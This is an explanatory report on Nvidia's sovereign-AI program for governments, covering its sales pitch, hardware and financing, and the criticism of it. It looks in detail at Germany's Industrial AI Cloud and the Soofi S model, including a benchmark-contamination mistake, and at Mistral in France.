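# Nvidia's sovereign-AI program: national models and computing power for governments

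## What Nvidia sells to governments, and the case it makes

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence whose infrastructure, data and models a country controls. Governments disagree on how much control this requires. Some are satisfied if a local company runs the data centre on their soil, while others want a model that domestic engineers trained from scratch. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), that developers use to train and run large AI models. Since 2024 Nvidia has argued that every country should own the data centres, data and models behind its AI, and it sells governments and their chosen companies most of what they need to do so. This business brought in over $30 billion in Nvidia's fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026.

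Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for 33 years, made the pitch in person, often to heads of government. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive while the board looks for a successor.

### The pitch from Dubai to the five-part framework

Huang made the first prominent statement of the argument in February 2024, when he spoke with Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Huang said every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence". According to Nvidia's account of the session, he said that sovereign AI codifies a society's culture, history and common sense, and that the country keeps ownership of its data. When Al Olama asked what he would do as the leader of a developing country, Huang said he would build infrastructure,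 beginning by putting the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model. He called this "not that costly" and not that hard. On the same day, Moro Hub, a company owned by Dubai's electricity and water authority, announced that it would build a data centre with Nvidia.

By July 2026 the speech had grown into a framework for national strategy, which Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, summarised for the data-centre trade. It has five elements:

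- treat AI as an economic and security priority;
- build a workforce that can use it;
- train models on local data;
- support a domestic ecosystem of AI companies;
- create locally owned AI factories, which is Nvidia's name for data centres built to train and run AI models.

Nvidia now puts the economy and security first and includes culture under the third heading, although culture led its argument in Dubai. Some of this predates the speech. Since 2019, Nvidia has helped countries train engineers and develop an AI industry through a programme called AI Nations.

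Nvidia makes four arguments in both versions. The cultural argument is that domestically trained models reflect regional dialects, local context and specialist fields better than imported ones, and that speech systems can help revive indigenous languages. The data argument is that a model hosted and run by a local operator can be subject to local law alone. The economic argument is that AI will matter to every industry, so AI factories will become what Huang calls the "bedrock of modern economies". The security argument covers energy, climate and, above all, cyber-defence. According to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang told analysts in August 2026 that a new group of security companies was building autonomous defences that would be impossible without open models.

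These arguments support different purchases. The cultural argument supports having a model that works well in the national language, but it could run in a rented data centre abroad. The data-control argument supports keeping the computers in the country, but they could run a foreign model. The economic argument is the least rigorous of the four. At the time of the Dubai speech, Nvidia cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $320 billion to the Middle East's economy by 2030. Such a gain would come largely from using AI, which a country can do without owning the means to produce it. The case for ownership needs another reason, such as the fear that a foreign supplier will raise prices or cut off access.

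Local hosting avoids involving a foreign cloud company, but Nvidia's advanced chips abroad are subject to American export law as well as local law, and the US government can attach conditions to their sale.

Nvidia's own examples are more modest than its pitch. The company says software agents from the firm ThinkDeep cut document searches at France's Ministry of Economy and Finance from two days to two minutes and saved 2 million euros for 10,000 employees, or 200 euros each. In Brazil, Widelabs makes it easier for prosecutors in the state of Rio Grande do Sul to search justice records. The Indian platform Sarvam is closest to what Huang described in Dubai, since it offers models and voice agents in the country's 22 official languages and runs on domestic infrastructure. All the figures are Nvidia's, and Tarre reports no independent check of them.

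### What is for sale

The bottom layer of what Nvidia sells is the chips and the network that joins them. A large model does not fit on one GPU, and training it takes hundreds or thousands of them exchanging results many times a second, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips do. Nvidia now sells complete racks that combine its GPUs, its own general-purpose processors and several kinds of networking. Data centres are usually sized by the electric power they draw, and Kress used revenue per gigawatt to show how far this has gone. Nvidia could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt with its Hopper generation of chips, $25 billion with the next one, Blackwell, and about $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which it began shipping in August 2026. Huang put the whole cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion, so Nvidia can receive about two thirds of it.

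The next layer is the design of the building, for which Nvidia publishes reference designs under the name DSX. A local company can follow these instead of working out its own equipment layout. Kress said that the designs bring capacity into service sooner and lower the cost per unit of output. They may be worth as much as the hardware to a first-time builder that has land and a power connection but no experience of such plants.

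Nvidia also provides software. Almost all AI code that runs on its chips uses CUDA, the company's programming platform. NeMo, which is built on CUDA, is a set of tools for preparing text, training models and adjusting them afterwards.

Nvidia also supplies Nemotron, a family of open language models. The third generation came out around the turn of 2026, along with datasets and software libraries, according to the company's annual results (Nvidia, 2026). Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data may remain secret. Nvidia releases much of Nemotron's training data and the training recipes, so an engineer in Tokyo or Bengaluru can see how Nvidia built the model and repeat parts of the work with local text. Nvidia also provides guard models, separate classifiers that label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, which a national developer can place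 in front of its own system.

Anyone can download Nemotron for free. This makes commercial sense for Nvidia because a ministry that downloads it still needs computers to adapt the model and serve it to the public, and Huang told analysts that nearly all open models run on Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia's newest offering is capital. It has bought shares in some of its customers, including Mistral in France, and in August 2026 Kress described a second method. A bank that finances a data centre usually wants a long contract with one big tenant, which a young cloud company serving many small customers cannot show. Nvidia therefore commits to paying for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it. This guarantees the cloud company a minimum revenue, so outside lenders can finance the project. In return, Nvidia takes a share of whatever the cloud company earns above that minimum. Kress said, "We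 get paid twice," once for the hardware and again from the rent.

### How a national model is made, and what it costs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests.

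A country that wants its own model can train one from scratch. It can also take someone else's base model and train it further on new text, for example in the national language, which is called continued pretraining. This costs far less, and the new model inherits what the first developer trained into the base model, along with its gaps.

The total number of parameters is a poor guide to cost. Many recent models divide most of their parameters into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. The parameters that take part in handling a given token are the active parameters, and they can be a tenth of the total or less. They are what counts in the usual estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes:

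training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes two, because each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another. When applied to the tokens of the main training run, it also leaves out post-training, which can take a large amount of computation for recent models.

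A hypothetical but typical model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A Hopper GPU in a well-run job sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the training takes about 417,000 GPU-hours, or 17 days on a thousand GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, this costs about $1.25 million. If the developer instead continues training the finished base model on 200 billion tokens of Hindi or Japanese, that takes 2% as much compute, and the same thousand GPUs finish in a little over eight hours. Failed runs, experiments, staff and text collection are extra, and may well cost more than the final run.

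So Huang's remark that a national language model is not that costly was fair for a model of this size. But Nvidia now sells computing power on a far larger scale than such a model needs. By Kress's figures, a 4.25-gigawatt site that OpenAI will use in the United States holds some 1.5 million GPUs, or about 350,000 per gigawatt. Teaching a model Hindi does not take even a tenth of a gigawatt, so the argument from culture does not justify buying on that scale. A government that does so is paying for the capacity to serve AI to a whole economy, to rent computing power to others, or to train models near the frontier, meaning the most capable general models at the time.

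### Who buys, and what counts as sovereign

Companies usually buy the chips, and ministries appear in Nvidia's examples mainly as users. Tarre writes that in some countries a state-owned telecom group or utility buys and runs the system, while in others the government backs a local cloud provider that rents capacity to public and private customers. A third kind of buyer is the national champion, a domestic company that a government backs to build or run its AI. In August 2026, Kress gave the example of Noetra, which she called Japan's national AI company.

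Cloud start-ups have become the program's main channel. The industry calls them neoclouds, to distinguish them from hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres serve the whole world. Kress listed Firebird in Armenia, Cassava Technologies in Africa, Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. She explained that a country will give land and power to a regional company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler".

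Nvidia has its own reason to prefer such customers, since in this part of the market it is least threatened by the chips its largest customers design. The hyperscalers can afford to design their own chips, and several do, but a neocloud in Armenia will not. Huang told the same analysts that customers of this kind do not buy chips one at a time and need somebody to build them an entire factory.

Kress told investors in February 2026 that sovereign sales had more than tripled in fiscal 2026, to over $30 billion. That is about 14% of the $215.9 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the year. She named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. Of the countries with the best-known deals, her list includes France but not Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, South Korea, Japan, India or Germany.

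Timing may explain part of this, since a government can announce a data centre years before the chips arrive. Nvidia's definition of sovereign sales probably matters too. The Netherlands is home to Nebius and Britain to Nscale, two neoclouds that Kress says Nvidia helped to build, and both sell capacity well beyond their home countries. She also said that hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. If Nvidia counts sales to such companies as sovereign, some of the $30 billion may have paid for computers that serve American technology companies. This is conjecture, but the published total does not rule it out.

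*NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, by the analyst Nick Patience (2026), reports that Nvidia's sovereign revenue rose by more than 80% on the year in the quarter to April 2026, and that its equipment was in use in nearly 40 countries. Patience argues that Nvidia uses "sovereign" mainly as a revenue category. As he reads Huang's remarks, it covers places where delay, reliability or regulation makes it impractical or politically unacceptable to depend on a hyperscaler's cloud. In policy debates, sovereignty often means more than this, such as independence from any outside technology supplier, including Nvidia.

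The next quarter's figures are another reason for care, because they are hard to square with the April figure. Kress said in August that sovereign sales, "primarily through the regional neoclouds", had grown 35% on the previous quarter and had more than tripled on the year. Sales that were 1.8 times their level of a year earlier and then rose by 35% would be about 2.4 times the level of spring 2025. They could be more than triple the level of summer 2025 only if sovereign sales fell by roughly a fifth between those two quarters, or if Nvidia changed what it counts. Either is possible, and a few large deliveries can change quarterly sales considerably.

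Since the spring of 2026 Nvidia has divided its data-centre revenue into hyperscale customers and a group called ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise), which includes the sovereign business. Patience puts ACIE revenue at $37 billion for the quarter to April. Kress said it then rose by 25% to $40 billion, which implies only $32 billion for the April quarter. Nvidia therefore seems to have reclassified about $5 billion of ACIE sales as hyperscale between one report and the next.

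Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. ACIE accounted for $47.5 billion of the data-centre revenue, up 195% on the year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The ACIE figure also includes sales to drug companies, trading firms and AI start-ups, so it is only an upper limit on sovereign sales.

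### A concession, or a purchase?

The main objection to the programme is that Nvidia sells it as a way to become independent, but governments that buy it then depend on Nvidia. Critics compare it with the oil concessions of the early twentieth century, with a country's data, land and electricity in place of the oil. Under a typical concession, a state that could not extract its own oil gave a foreign company the right to do so for decades in return for a royalty. In 1901 Persia granted a sixty-year concession that promised the state 16% of the profits. The foreign company owned the wells and tankers and employed the engineers, and when Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, it could hardly sell its oil without them.

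The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the concession-holder owned the equipment and took away the product, whereas a national cloud company that buys Nvidia's racks owns them, keeps the data and can run any model it likes. This is the core of Nvidia's reply. Kress stressed in August that Nvidia owns no cloud and is "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud". Huang added, in FactSet's transcript, that companies should rent intelligence wherever they can, but that "surely every country" also needs to build its own AI. He said open models have made this possible because they are now good enough to compete with the frontier. A ministry that has downloaded an open model can inspect it, retrain it and keep it running whatever happens to the developer, none of which it can do with a model it reaches only through an American company's servers.

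The reply is more convincing about models than about machines, because chips age. Kress told analysts that Vera Rubin delivers thirty times the output per megawatt of the best Blackwell systems. If that is even roughly right, a national data centre that stops buying new chips will soon be expensive to run. She also said the owners of the OpenAI site could replace its computers several times over twenty years. The same holds for a site in Riyadh or Munich, where each replacement is another purchase from abroad. Older chips still have value, and Patience notes that rents for Nvidia's H100 and A100 rose by 20% and 15% in the first months of 2026, but those prices reflect a shortage. Kress expects supply to fall short of demand at least until the end of fiscal 2028, roughly January 2028, and during a shortage the supplier has a large say in who gets the next generation and when.

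Software also makes it harder for the buyer to leave Nvidia. Open models can in principle run on a rival's chips, and some do. But a national laboratory whose engineers have spent three years writing for CUDA would have to redo part of that work before switching. The cheaper and more complete Nvidia's package is at the start, the more work the laboratory would have to redo.

Where Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's revenue and takes a share of what comes in above the guaranteed minimum, it keeps earning money from the national data centre after the sale. The local operator is then paying the foreign company, whereas under an oil concession the foreign company paid the host state a royalty on its earnings. The operator does get a building that its bank would otherwise have refused to finance, and Nvidia loses money if the customers do not come.

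Open models are the best part of Nvidia's reply, but they may come to depend on Nvidia more than they do now. Hugging Face runs the site from which most developers download open models, and many national laboratories publish theirs there. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer. Anyone who has already downloaded a model keeps the copy, and a laboratory can publish its files elsewhere. But if the purchase goes through, a government that chose open models to keep control will get its chips, its software and often its base model from Nvidia, and will publish the result on a site Nvidia owns.

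## Germany: the Industrial AI Cloud and the Soofi S model

In Germany, Deutsche Telekom installed Nvidia's machines with private money, and a publicly funded research consortium used some of them to train Soofi S, a German-English language model. The consortium also took the model's design and most of its training text from Nvidia. It calls the model sovereign and has published an inventory of almost everything it used, so anyone can work out how much of the model came from Nvidia.

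### A private data centre with a public customer

Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom announced the project in June 2025, during a European tour on which Huang met Chancellor Friedrich Merz (Tech Edition, 2025). Nvidia would supply the equipment for an "industrial AI cloud", and Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecoms company, would run it for European manufacturers. In November the companies valued the partnership at 1 billion euros, according to Reuters (Ersen, Kaesebier and colleagues). Deutsche Telekom expected the site to raise Germany's AI computing power by around 50%. The site opened on 4 February 2026 in a former bank data centre in Munich.

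Silicon.eu's *Industrial AI Cloud for European Manufacturers on German Soil* reported over 10,000 GPUs at the time of the first announcement. Telekom's statement on the opening, Kühn's *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, puts the number at nearly 10,000. The site uses two kinds of chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The B200 chips, which come in servers of eight, are built for training and running large models, while the RTX PRO chips also suit graphics and engineering simulation. This mix fits the customers Telekom wanted. Siemens offers its simulation software on the site, the Munich company Agile Robots develops its robotics models there, and PhysicsX simulates the behaviour of machine parts. Fierce Network's *DT and Nvidia build sovereign Industrial AI Cloud* also lists the American search company Perplexity among the early partners.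 At the opening, customers were using just over a third of the capacity.

Polarise, a German data-centre builder, constructs and operates the cloud's specialised infrastructure, from the power supply to the racks (Polarise, 2025). Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems runs the cloud on top of it, and SAP adds business software. Nvidia supplies the servers and much of the software, including the commercial package AI Enterprise and the simulation platform Omniverse.

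Deutsche Telekom called the project a "purely private-sector initiative". The financing was private, although the German state and its development bank KfW together own more than a quarter of Telekom. Public money came in through a customer, Leibniz University Hannover. According to Langkamp's *European sovereignty*, another Telekom statement, the university gave Telekom a contract worth tens of millions to host SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), a research project that the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy funds. The contract reserved about 130 B200 servers, with over 1,000 GPUs, from March 2026. The German state is therefore renting roughly a tenth of the site's chips, and Telekom bears the risk of finding customers for the rest.

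### How the consortium trained Soofi S

The German AI Association coordinates SOOFI, a consortium of research institutes and two start-ups. The institutes include two Fraunhofer institutes and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The consortium's stated goal was a model of around 100 billion parameters to replace Teuken, an earlier German-led model with 7 billion. Soofi S is a smaller first step, with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium trained it between 24 March and 13 May 2026.

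The model has 52 layers of three types. In a standard language model, every layer that relates words to one another stores a record of each earlier token and rereads all of them to produce the next one, so long texts take a lot of time and computing power. Only 6 layers of Soofi S work this way. Another 23, called Mamba-2 layers, keep a summary of fixed size and update it with each token. Each of the remaining 23 has 128 experts, from which the router picks 6 per token, and 2 more that are always used. On a single B200, with 32 users each supplying a text of 40,000 tokens, the model generated about 4,800 tokens a second, 9.2 times as many as Ministral 3 14B, a conventional model from France's Mistral. The difference would be noticeable to a German company running a model on a few servers of its own.

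Training took 26.7 trillion tokens in three phases:

| Phase | Tokens used | German share of the text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 trillion | 7.2% | broad knowledge from varied text |
| 2 | 6.6 trillion | 15.3% | skills and better German, from selected text |
| 3 | 0.1 trillion | 3.5% | handling documents of up to a million tokens |

In the first phase, each training step changes the parameters by a large amount. In the second, the steps shrink to a hundredth of that size so that the model settles. Developers therefore save their best text for the second phase. For this phase, the consortium dropped the weaker web pages and added code, worked problems and German text. It then trained the model on a further 0.3 trillion tokens but discarded the result because the scores did not clearly improve.

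To choose the German text, the team first trained small models with 12 mixtures on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Each run used 100 billion tokens and the same English portion. The best mixture combined web pages, PDF documents, translations, openly licensed text and newspapers. The model whose German training text came almost entirely from PDFs was the worst at predicting German text, probably because official and scholarly documents cover too little of the language.

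The project was limited more by a shortage of good German text than by computing power. In the first phase, the model trained on the same selection of high-quality German web pages more than eight times. The German share rose to 15.3% in the second phase because of machine translation. Of the 965 billion German tokens in that phase, 571 billion are a translation of ClimbMix, a mostly English web collection compiled by Nvidia researchers. Without that translation, the German share would have been about 6.9%, slightly lower than in the first phase. Much of the added text therefore gives the model practice in German but contains little that Germans wrote about their own country.

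### What came from Nvidia

The consortium adopted the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano, a model that NVIDIA (2025) released that December, unchanged. It also used Nemotron's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. It chose Nvidia's open-source Megatron-Bridge over its own training software because Megatron-Bridge already supported the new architecture. The chips are Nvidia's, and so are the links between the eight chips in a server and the InfiniBand network that joins the servers. Droste and colleagues thank Nvidia's staff for their help.

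Soofi S's developers give practical reasons for reusing the design of Nvidia's model. Common open-source programs for running models already supported it, so a company could run Soofi S efficiently from the first day. Reusing the design also provided an unusually good experimental control, because Nvidia's model has the same structure but different training data.

Nvidia's share of the data is larger than the word "sovereign" would suggest. The inventory lists every source in the first phase, with the number of times the model was to read it. Nvidia's own datasets add up as follows:

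| Nvidia data in the first phase | Billion tokens, counting repeats |
|---|---|
| General web text | 11,601 |
| Code | 3,375 |
| Science, reasoning and instruction examples | 2,920 |
| Mathematics | 1,056 |
| A further set of reasoning examples | 60 |
| Total from Nvidia | 19,012 |
| Whole first-phase collection | 23,051 |

That is 82.5% of the collection. The token counts come from the datasets' public descriptions and are approximate, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion. In the second phase, 59% of the tokens came directly from Nvidia's datasets, or about 81% if ClimbMix and its German translation are included.

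Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nvidia sorted the pages by quality, removed duplicates, recovered formulas and code that other tools had garbled, and used language models to rephrase good pages or turn them into questions and answers. This work is expensive, requires experience, and has a large effect on how good a model becomes. The consortium chose and translated the German text, decided the proportions and carried out the training run. Wolfgang Nejdl of Leibniz University, whom Langkamp quotes, promised models "entirely in European hands", which describes who controls the finished Soofi S better than it describes where the materials used to build it came from.

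The consortium could have continued training Nemotron 3 Nano on German, since Nvidia already listed German among the model's supported languages. This would have been much cheaper, and the result would still have shared most of its training data with Soofi S. Starting from scratch gave the consortium a complete record of the model's training, the freedom to change the English text as well as the German, and a team that has now trained a model on this scale.

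### The computing power it took

For Soofi S, the usual estimate of training compute comes to:

6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (26.7 × 10^12) ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The consortium also reports about 253,000 GPU-hours, which is consistent with the operation count. That is 9.1 × 10^8 seconds of work by a single GPU, so each chip performed an average of 5.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is 25% of a B200's theoretical maximum of about 2.25 × 10^15 at the numerical precision used, which is ordinary for a model that has to pass tokens between experts on different chips.

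The team used up to 512 GPUs, which could have delivered the run's 253,000 GPU-hours in 21 days, but the run lasted about 50. On average, only about 210 GPUs were in use, perhaps because the team began with fewer or stopped between stages. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) gives the number of GPUs as up to 1,024, close to what the contract reserved and twice what the consortium says it used.

At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $1 million. The GPUs reserved under the contract could do it in ten days. Most of the tens of millions must therefore have paid for other things, such as experiments, later training and the larger model, Soofi L, which was already in training in July 2026. Training Soofi S from scratch was a modest expense by comparison, and the team had good reason to practise because it intended to build a model three times as large.

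These figures also cast doubt on two of Telekom's claims about the site. Kühn gives its total computing power as up to 0.5 exaFLOPS, or 5 × 10^17 operations a second. But at the average rate above, 512 chips, about a twentieth of the total, perform 2.9 × 10^17. Telekom was probably counting the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, which these chips do much more slowly, so its figure greatly understates what the site can do for AI. Kühn also writes that all 450 million people in the EU could use a chatbot on it at the same time. That would mean 45,000 users for each of the 10,000 GPUs. Even with a model as fast as Soofi S, each user would get about one token every nine seconds at the speed the consortium measured, and perhaps one a second with short questions and better scheduling.

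Outside critics also complained that the run used far too much text. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), they cited the Chinchilla scaling laws, Google DeepMind's 2022 finding that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Soofi S had about 840 per parameter, or 8,300 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the project's technical leads, answered that the old ratio does not hold for mixture-of-experts models, and that Nvidia had trained its own on up to 25 trillion tokens. A simpler defence is that the Chinchilla ratio minimises training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. If thousands of companies are to run a model, it makes sense to use more compute in training and keep the model small.

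### How good it is

Droste and colleagues tested Soofi S against 15 other base models under identical conditions. They first compared it with fully open models, whose developers publish the parameters and either the training data or a recipe for it. Soofi S had the highest average of these models in both German and English. In German it averaged 85.3, 5.9 points more than Apertus 70B, a Swiss model with about twenty times as many active parameters. In English it averaged 77.3, 1.5 points more than Olmo 3 32B, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 scored higher on a few English tests, including one that requires reasoning over a passage of text, which it led by 5.7 points.

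Against Nemotron 3 Nano and open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, Soofi S did well without winning. The table also includes the two strongest fully open rivals:

| Model | English average | German average | German proficiency | Knowledge of Germany | Recent coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 77.3 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 61.2 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 76.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 59.7 | 38.1 |
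| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 81.3 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 61.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 79.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 57.6 | 22.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B (Mistral) | 77.8 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 60.4 | 27.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 71.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 50.4 | 6.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.8 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 32.1 |

The Chinese model Qwen3.5, which is about the same size as Soofi S and also activates about 3 billion parameters, scores higher in both languages. Its lead is widest in German competition mathematics, where it scored 76.5 and Soofi S scored 56.0. None of the models in the table was at the frontier when Soofi S came out.

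The comparison with Nemotron 3 Nano is the most informative because the two models have the same architecture and differ mainly in their data. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher on the German average and 15.1 points higher on German proficiency, with no loss on the English average. But on questions about Germany itself, drawn from sources such as driving-licence tests and school subjects, it scored only 1.5 points higher and tied with Qwen3.5. This supports Nvidia's cultural argument only in part, because Soofi S writes noticeably better German than Nemotron but is only slightly better at answering questions about the country. That would be expected if much of the added German text was translated.

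Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of German text, because the consortium also changed the English part. For example, it more than doubled the share of high-quality web pages, to 15.5% of the first phase. Soofi S beat Nemotron by 81.0 to 64.2 on one set of English mathematics problems, a gap that the German text is unlikely to explain.

The second phase also included practice questions, paraphrased from the training portions of 25 standard tests, in English and German, and repeated ten times. Other laboratories do similar things, and the questions made up only about 0.05% of the text. But such practice teaches the form of a test as well as its substance, and Nvidia's model probably had much less of it in German. The last column of the table gives some reason for caution. Soofi S beat all the other models in the table on two English coding tests that have circulated online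 for years, but scored 7 points below Nemotron on a newer one whose creators took care to keep the problems out of training data.

A more serious problem was that the practice questions included paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Outsiders found them in the published data, in both languages, soon after the release. GPQA has no training portion, but its single file of test questions is labeled "train" by default. The consortium's program selected files by label, so it took the whole test. In a full audit, the team found three more tests with the same problem, none of which it had used to evaluate the model. The first version of the results had listed a 9.6-point lead over Nemotron on GPQA among the benefits of the German recipe. The team removed GPQA from the results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and began checking training text against its test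 questions.

Nobody on the team noticed the mistake during training, because the GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 in small steps, much like the scores on other tests. Most open-weight developers keep their training data secret, so an outsider could not have found the same mistake in their models. This is the project's best evidence for publishing training data, and the scores of models with secret data deserve at least as much suspicion as Soofi S's. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a start-up in the consortium, confirmed the results with questions it had kept private, but a test by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing.

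Soofi S accepts up to a million tokens, but it does poorly on one long-text task, which could matter in industrial use. Its accuracy at finding the most frequent words in a text falls to about 3% at 256,000 tokens and above, while Nemotron's stays above 60%. Droste and colleagues attribute this to their third training phase, which included long documents but no exercises in searching and counting across them. The two models are fairly close on the other long-text tasks.

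### From base model to product

All these scores are for the base model, but most companies need the post-trained version. According to The Decoder, dialogue and step-by-step reasoning versions were in beta testing in late July 2026, and the consortium expected to release them within weeks under a permissive licence. The project's website, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, stated that summer that there had been no general release for direct use, and invited companies and public bodies to apply with an idea for a trial. Ermisch reported in September that organisations were eager for trial access.

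Interest in trials is weak evidence of uptake. The number of downloads or users would also be a poor measure, because the consortium is targeting technical and regulatory documents, code and software agents inside companies, and has said that it did not intend Soofi S as another general chatbot. It would be better evidence if a manufacturer or ministry replaced an American or Chinese model with Soofi S and continued to use it.

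Soofi S also has a German competitor in Kolibri, an open-weight model for German and English that the company Aleph Alpha released on 3 October 2026. It has 78 billion parameters, of which about 3.5 billion are active. Kumar (2026) writes in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* that the company trained it from scratch on infrastructure in Germany and Finland and published it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), it is not the strongest open-weight reasoning model, and its appeal lies in its German and its attention to European law. A German company that wants a domestic model can now choose between a private supplier and a public consortium, and will probably care more about whose model works and comes with support than about who trained one from scratch.

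### What Nvidia or Washington could take away

In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and companies outside the United States lost it overnight. Jörg Bienert, who coordinates the Soofi project, told Ermisch that the decision had been a wake-up call. Users who have downloaded Soofi S don't face that risk, whatever Nvidia, the consortium or either government decides. The model fits on one B200, so running it doesn't require a large data centre.

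The same holds for the data, architecture and training program behind the model. Nvidia cannot in practice recall the consortium's copies of its datasets. They are small relative to the Munich site's storage capacity of about 20 petabytes, since 16 trillion tokens take up very roughly 65 terabytes as plain text. The architecture and the training program are public. Anyone repeating the training run without the consortium's copies could still obtain about 99% of the text, although much of it is hosted on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. The rest is a German archive of 193 million articles from 916 newspapers and trade journals, which the consortium licensed commercially and may not pass on.

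If the United States stopped exporting chips to Germany, or Nvidia served other customers first, the machines in Munich would keep working, but Telekom could not expand the site or replace machines that wore out or became too expensive to run. Training successors to Soofi S would suffer first, and serving the current model would suffer last, because a few dozen GPUs could answer a large number of users.

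Nvidia could also end support and updates for its commercial software. This would hurt manufacturers using the site more than the Soofi team, which relies mainly on open-source programs. A company that has built a simulation of its factory in Omniverse cannot download Omniverse's source code and maintain it alone. Running the site in Germany does not solve this problem, but it does keep customers' confidential designs under German law and German operators. That protection matters much more for industry than it did for training Soofi S, because nearly all of the training text was already public.

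Nvidia could also stop publishing. Soofi S would be unaffected, but the consortium would have to prepare the next model's data from older Nvidia releases and other collections, such as those of the Allen Institute and the European HPLT project. The consortium could go back to its own training program, and its staff now know how to use one on hundreds of GPUs. Judging roughly by the scores of Apertus and Olmo 3, whose developers prepared their own data, the next model might lose several points in German and fewer in English. A German ministry could accept a model of that quality. Finding a thousand new GPUs without Nvidia would be much harder than doing without its releases.

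## France and Mistral, and Nvidia's investments across Europe

The German consortium built Soofi S using Nvidia's model design and mostly Nvidia's training text. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mistral, by contrast, designs and trains its own large models, runs its own data centres, and mainly needs hardware from Nvidia. Nvidia owns shares in Mistral, and the two companies are developing another model together.

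### The Paris announcements of June 2025

Mistral and Nvidia announced Mistral Compute, a cloud service, at Nvidia's Paris conference on 11 June 2025. Mistral offered customers anything from bare servers to a fully managed platform, as an alternative to American and Chinese providers (Mistral, 2025). The first partners included the bank BNP Paribas, the railway company SNCF and the defence company Thales. President Emmanuel Macron endorsed Mistral's work with Nvidia. The French state has since helped Mistral mainly through its investment bank, Bpifrance, which owns shares in the company and has lent it money.

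Accounts differ on the number and model of the chips. NVIDIA (2025) promised 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems" in the first phase, a name that covers the GB200 and the later GB300. A year later, NVIDIA reported that 18,000 GB200 systems were running. But the law firm Gide, which advised Mistral on its first loan, describes a purchase of 13,800 GB300 GPUs for the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The two figures could both be roughly right if the 18,000 includes some 4,000 GB200s that Mistral installed first.

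The power supply fits this reading. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral trained its latest model on 4,000 GPUs. It used a 10-megawatt cluster, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). At the same 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 44-megawatt site can power about 17,600. So Mistral probably has about 18,000 GPUs there, three quarters of them GB300s.

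Nvidia announced deals in several other countries on the same day. Few figures have been published on what has since gone into service outside France and Germany. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom's cloud opened with nearly all of its promised 10,000 GPUs.

| Country | Promised in June 2025 | Reported in service |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral: 18,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in a first phase | about 18,000 by June 2026 |
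| Britain | Nebius and Nscale: 14,000 Blackwell GPUs in a first phase | no figure |
| Italy | Domyn: Colosseum, a Grace Blackwell supercomputer of unstated size | no figure |
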